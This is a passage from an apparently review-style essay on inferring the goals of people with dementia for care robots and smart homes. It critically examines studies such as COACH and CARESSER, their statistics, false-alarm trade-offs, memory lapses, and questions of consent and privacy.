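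*Intention Inference in a Dynamic Multi-Goal Environment* (Ong, Quieta and Basura, 2020) models a nurse, so the observed agent is the caregiver. In *Introducing CARESSER*, Andriella, Torras and colleagues (2022) taught a robot to help patients the way a therapist does.

| Study | Whose behaviour it models | What the program infers | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and Cook | Resident | A routine | Eight older people |
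| Akbari and Sartipi | Resident | A routine | One woman |
| Mihailidis and colleagues | Person with dementia | The step reached; the goal is known | Six people with dementia |
| Zapata and colleagues | Person walking | Possible goals, without probabilities | 11 people, after tests in simulation |
| Ong and colleagues | Nurse | A probability for each goal | People playing a nurse in a simulation |
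| Andriella and colleagues | Therapist, and the patient's abilities | A policy for helping | 22 patients and one therapist |

A brief search found no study that compares IRL with uniform action choice for inferring goals in care, so we can't estimate from these six studies how much better IRL would do.

### Routines in smart-home data

Lin and Cook used recordings from motion and door sensors in eight homes. Four of the residents were cognitively healthy. The other four had mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking that is less severe than dementia, and one of these also had early dementia. The recordings lasted between 149 and 1,788 days.

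The researchers divided each floor plan into a grid and treated each day as one demonstration. At every step, the resident could stay in the same square or move to one of the eight around it. The reward was a weighted sum of 14 features. Ten measured the time spent in places such as the bedroom or at the stove, and four measured how much the resident moved about in a place. To find the weights, Lin and Cook used relative entropy IRL, which gives a day's path the probability

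P(path) = Q(path) × exp(reward of the path) / Z

where Q is the path's probability under a reference policy, which can be uniform. If all the weights are zero, the model is the same as the reference. The uniform distribution is therefore an ingredient of the method here, not a rival that the learned model had to beat.

Residents with cognitive decline had higher weights for time in the bedroom, and healthy residents had higher weights for time in the living room and kitchen. Lin and Cook also compared each resident's weights at the beginning and end of the recordings. The average p-value was 0.40 for residents with decline and 0.43 for healthy residents. Lin and Cook interpret these figures as the probability that behaviour stayed the same, but a p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing has changed. Few of the changes were statistically significant,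 and a gap of 0.03 between two groups of four people is very weak evidence that routines change faster in people with cognitive decline.

A classifier that predicted residents' diagnoses from the weights was 84% accurate. With eight test cases, accuracy would have to be a multiple of 12.5%, so the researchers probably tested it on single months, of which they had 208. If so, its training data usually included other months from the same home, and it could do well by recognising the resident. Also, 148 of the 208 months came from healthy residents, so always predicting "healthy" would be right 71% of the time.

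The weights don't distinguish what people like from what they can do. Movement near the toilet was one of the clearest differences between the two groups, but Lin and Cook note that some residents with decline had other health and mobility problems. Under this model, someone who needs ten minutes to get up from the toilet will seem to value time in the bathroom.

Akbari and Sartipi used seven months of recordings of a woman at home. They combined each activity with its length and the time of day, which gave 37 types of event, such as a short meal at night. Their program uses the latest ten events to score every type as a possible next event. It flags a possible change in behaviour if the actual next event has a low score.

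The paper calls these scores rewards, but the researchers trained the program only to predict the next event, so it is closer to behavioural cloning than to IRL. By the end of training, its log loss was about 2.5 nats, compared with 3.6 for a uniform guess among the 37 event types. Both figures measure prediction of the next event rather than inference of a goal, so they don't supply the missing comparison. The 2.5 also comes from the training data, where predictions based only on how often each event occurs would beat the uniform guess too.

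To test whether the program could detect changes, Akbari and Sartipi altered some of the sequences. They changed the durations in half of these, swapped two related activities in 30% (so that the woman ate before cooking, for instance) and shuffled the rest. They then balanced the numbers of normal and altered sequences. Their program had an F1 score of 0.76, compared with 0.67 for a recurrent neural network and 0.69 for BERT, a language model. A program that flags every sequence in a balanced set has an F1 score of 0.67, so the recurrent network and BERT were hardly better than that.

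The balanced test also makes the alarms look more reliable than they would be in a home. The program caught 81% of the altered sequences, and 72% of its alarms were correct, which implies that it flagged about 32% of the normal sequences. If one sequence in 100 were abnormal, only about one alarm in 40 would be correct.

### Copying a therapist

CARESSER is a method for teaching a robot to supervise a memory and attention exercise. The patient must pick five of 15 numbered tokens and put them in order, for example the odd numbers from highest to lowest. The robot chooses among seven levels of help, from telling the patient it is their turn to handing them the right token.

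A psychologist first ran six sessions with each of 22 patients, who had mild dementia or mild cognitive impairment, and answered questions about each patient's abilities. The program used this information to estimate how likely the therapist was to give each kind of help and how likely the patient was to succeed. It then

1. simulated many more sessions from these estimates;
2. applied maximum causal entropy IRL to the simulated therapist's choices;
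3. derived a policy for the robot from the learned reward;
4. updated the estimates after each real session with the robot, and started again.

The therapist's average rating of the robot's help rose from 3.5 out of 5 in the first session to 4.8 in the sixth. Since the same therapist had given the demonstrations, the ratings are mainly evidence that the robot learned to help as this therapist would, and another therapist might have preferred something else.

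Patients needed 9.4 attempts per exercise with the robot and 11.6 with the therapist; the minimum is five. However, every patient worked with the therapist first and with the robot a week later. Andriella and colleagues think practice is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the patients already knew this type of exercise and had trouble remembering things, but they couldn't check this with only one order of testing. The patients also found the exercise more mentally demanding with the robot, rating it 6.3 out of 10, compared with 5.2 with the therapist.

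It isn't clear how much IRL contributed. The simulator already contained a probability for each kind of help in each situation, and the study compared the robot with the therapist, not with a robot that used those probabilities directly. The robot also didn't need to infer the patient's goal, because the rules of the exercise specified it.

### Where a nurse or a resident is going

The nurse model of Ong and colleagues does infer goals. It is meant for places like hospitals, where an emergency can interrupt a nurse's task, so it maintains a probability for each possible intention and uses these to predict the nurse's path. A robot could then plan its movements around the nurse. The researchers tested the model on people who controlled a nurse in a simulated environment. They call its performance excellent, but the published abstract includes no performance figures or baseline. The participants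 had no real patients to care for, so they may also have behaved differently from nurses.

Zapata and colleagues built a robot that watches a person cross a room with a ball on the floor. It treats every object in the person's field of view as a possible destination and simulates the walk to each, using its own route planner as a model of the person. If any of these walks ends in a collision, the robot looks for a place to stand that would make the person go around the ball. It doesn't calculate how probable each destination is, so it can act on an unlikely one as readily as on a likely one.

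In 167 simulated runs, the robot detected every danger but also raised 34 false alarms. The researchers discarded another 13 runs in which it detected no intention, and it would have missed any danger in those.

Six people then steered the simulated walker with a joystick, and five others crossed a real room while reading. All eleven got past the obstacle safely after the robot moved towards it. Zapata and colleagues don't describe any of them as older or impaired. The five who crossed the real room were surprised to varying degrees, and a surprise could be dangerous for somebody unsteady on their feet.

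### Prompting by a hand-built model

COACH predates most of this work, and its designers built its model by hand instead of learning it from demonstrations. The model is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, in which the system can't observe the whole state and has to work with probabilities. COACH uses a camera to track the person's hands and the towel, and from this estimates which of five steps the person has completed, how responsive they are that day and how severe their dementia is. It can then wait, give a spoken prompt with more or less detail, add a video or call the caregiver.

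In the 2008 trial, six people with moderate or severe dementia each washed their hands on 40 days, alternating two weeks without COACH and two weeks with it, twice over. The five people with moderate dementia completed an average of 4.4 of the five steps without the caregiver's help when COACH was off and 4.9 when it was on. The caregiver had to intervene 1.7 times per wash without COACH and 0.6 times with it. Two of the five had needed almost no help to begin with. The woman with severe dementia needed the caregiver about 15 times per wash with or without COACH.

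COACH gave 147 correct prompts and 152 needless ones, and 18 times it failed to prompt a person who had made a mistake. Of the needless prompts, 107 told the person to use the soap, including 59 given after the person had finished washing. The designers had made COACH's confidence that the task was complete fade over time, so that it could recover from reaching this conclusion by mistake. COACH was therefore liable to tell people who dried their hands slowly to start again.

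A small assumed chance of change can have this effect in any model that keeps updating its probabilities. Suppose a model assumes a 2% chance each second that clean hands need washing again, and nothing it observes can rule this out. After 30 seconds of drying, the model's probability that the hands are still clean has fallen to 0.98³⁰, or 55%. Mihailidis and colleagues decided to end the guidance as soon as COACH was sufficiently sure that the person had finished.

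### Why dementia strains every likelihood

Goal inference methods usually assume that the agent remembers its goal while pursuing it. In a preliminary study for CARESSER, patients with mild or moderate dementia very often forgot the aim of the exercise, and the therapist had to remind them. In earlier trials of COACH, some people who had started washing their hands went on to wash their face or the towel.

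#### Repeated steps

Suppose the person in the kitchen fills the kettle, walks away, and comes back to fill it again. In a strict plan library, filling the kettle is no longer a pending step for tea and was never a step towards medicine, so the action has zero probability under both goals and the program can't explain it. With the 5% allowance for slips, the action has the same small probability under both goals and doesn't change the posterior. In a rational-planner model, the repetition is also a waste of time whatever the goal. None of these models allows for the most natural explanation, that the person still wants tea and has forgotten filling the kettle.

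To use it, the observer has to distinguish the actual state of the kitchen from the state the person remembers. This is especially important with medicine. Suppose someone has just taken a tablet and there is a 20% chance that they have already forgotten it. They open the pill box again, which they would do half the time if they had forgotten and 1% of the time if they remembered. The probability that they have forgotten is then

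(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 93%

A model that assumes perfect memory would treat opening the medicine box as a meaningless slip, but the person may be about to take a second dose.

#### Abandoned steps

Treating a lack of progress towards a goal as evidence against it can mislead an observer just when the person needs help. In the space station example, each unrelated action halved the odds of the unfinished goal. Suppose a person has filled the kettle and the model assigns a 95% probability to tea as the goal. They then sit down, turn on the television and do three other unrelated things. If each action again halves the odds, the probability of tea falls to 37%. This is sensible if the person has changed their mind, but if they have forgotten the tea, the helper becomes less likely to remind them the longer they have forgotten it.

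#### Skipped steps

A policy learned from the person avoids some of these problems. If someone usually opens three cupboards before finding a cup, the policy will include the detour, and a program using it can still infer that they are making tea. But the program can also treat an error as a habit. One woman in the COACH trial consistently left out the soap. If a program learned from recordings in which she skipped it nine times out of ten, it would give skipping the soap a probability of 90%. If it also flagged unusual actions, it would flag the one time she used the soap.

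A record of the person's errors helps an observer infer the goal. A helper also needs a separate description of how the task should go, like the five steps in COACH, to identify what has gone wrong. A program could use the learned policy to work out that the woman is washing her hands, and the list of steps to detect that she hasn't used soap.

Even then, the program can't tell whether she forgot the soap or didn't want it. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies here, because either can produce the same movements. When COACH prompted her, she often answered, "No thank you, I don't want to", which is evidence that she didn't want the soap, but she did respond when a human caregiver asked.

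### Needless prompts and missed needs

The probability threshold for giving a prompt, like the one for bringing the pill box, depends on the costs of the two possible errors:

cost of a needless prompt / (cost of a needless prompt + cost of a missed need)

If failing to warn about a second dose is 50 times as bad as a needless warning, the threshold for warning is about 2%. For soap, the two errors might be equally bad, which gives a threshold of 50%. A single threshold for the whole house would be wrong for at least one of them.

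The table compares how often three of the systems caught a need or danger and how often their prompts or alarms were correct.

| System | Share of needs or dangers caught | Share of prompts or alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| COACH | 89% | 49% |
| Robot of Zapata and colleagues | 100%, excluding the 13 discarded runs | 61% |
| Program of Akbari and Sartipi | 81% | 72%, with half of the sequences abnormal |

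The three systems can't be ranked because their tasks differ too much, but all of them raised many false alarms. Zapata and colleagues consider false alarms better than missed dangers, which can end in a fall.

The COACH trial suggests that needless prompts can be more harmful than they seem. They irritated and confused some participants. One woman would ask what she had done, then tell COACH to "Shut up". Confused or frustrated participants were less likely to finish the task, even if later prompts were correct. A man who tended to follow prompts, right or wrong, often went back to an earlier step and then needed the caregiver to reorient him. Participants usually couldn't finish alone after a missed prompt either, but COACH would often call the caregiver. This tended to cause less frustration than a needless prompt.

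The formula treats each prompt separately, so it leaves out this loss of trust. Participants completed a step in response to only 30 of the 147 correct prompts. Some might have responded to more if they had heard fewer wrong prompts, but the trial didn't test this. A helper could also choose something milder than a prompt, such as moving the cup into view.

### Few labels and a changing person

A person who has forgotten why they came into the kitchen can't reliably say what they want, so the simple method of labelling recordings by asking people is unreliable here. Mihailidis and colleagues argue that neither people with Alzheimer's disease nor overworked caregivers can reasonably be expected to give explicit feedback, even by pressing a button. Caregivers could label the recordings with their own guesses, but the program would then learn their assumptions too.

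Some researchers use simulated patients instead. In *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance* (2025), a simulated person with dementia can be forgetful, confused, angry or disengaged, in any combination, which gives 16 states. The robot learns which kind of help works in each. In *Human-Centered AI for Dementia Care*, Chang, Wang and colleagues have so far used a simulator to test prompts that remind people with early dementia to eat and drink. Simulation lets a robot make its worst mistakes before it works with patients. But how well it then helps them depends on how well the designers understood dementia, which only tests with patients can check.

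Recordings of real people can also go out of date quickly. During the first two weeks with COACH, the woman with severe dementia completed a step after five of 33 correct prompts. In the final two weeks, she didn't complete a step after any of the 40 correct prompts. A model of her responses from the first period would have overestimated how often she would respond a month later. A general measure of dementia isn't a good substitute for personal data, because scores on a standard test of cognitive impairment did not reliably predict how well the participants washed their hands or responded to COACH.

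Continually updating the model is the obvious solution, but it can hide a decline. After each session, CARESSER gives the new data a weight of 60% and the old estimates 40%. Suppose a program that looks for changes in routine did the same, and a woman who used soap 90% of the time stopped using it. The learned probability of using soap would fall to 36% after one update, 14% after two and 6% after three, by which time the program would classify washing without soap as normal. One solution is to keep two models, a recent one to infer what she is doing and an older one to show how her behaviour has changed.

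### Consent and privacy at home

The people whose goals are hardest to infer may also be the least able to consent to observation. CARESSER's participants had to sign a consent form, and the researchers excluded people who were legally incapable or had severe apathy, so its results apply to patients who could agree to take part. In the COACH trial, substitute decision makers gave written consent for the participants. This let the researchers include people with more severe dementia, but these people hadn't themselves agreed to a camera in the washroom.

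Consent given months earlier may not show whether a person accepts help today. Two people withdrew their consent during the CARESSER study. Someone with severe dementia may not be able to withdraw formally, but they can still turn away, get upset or say no. If a helper treats every refusal as a symptom, it can't learn that the person dislikes the soap, and will keep prompting them to do something they don't want to do.

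The choice of sensors affects privacy as well as accuracy. *Routine-Deviation Detection in Smart-Home Sensor Networks Using GRU Prediction* describes motion and door sensors as a way to monitor older people while preserving their privacy, unlike cameras or wearable devices. These sensors don't record faces or conversations, but Lin and Cook used them to measure how long people spent at the toilet and then to predict whether they had cognitive decline. A resident who agreed to reminders about tablets may not have expected the same data to support a diagnosis.

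More detailed data would make goal inference easier. A motion sensor can show that someone is in the kitchen, but a camera may be needed to show whether they picked up the tea tin or the pill box. A sensor on the pill box lid would detect the box being opened without filming anyone. But the designer has to know in advance which goals matter, and the sensor couldn't distinguish the resident from a visitor.
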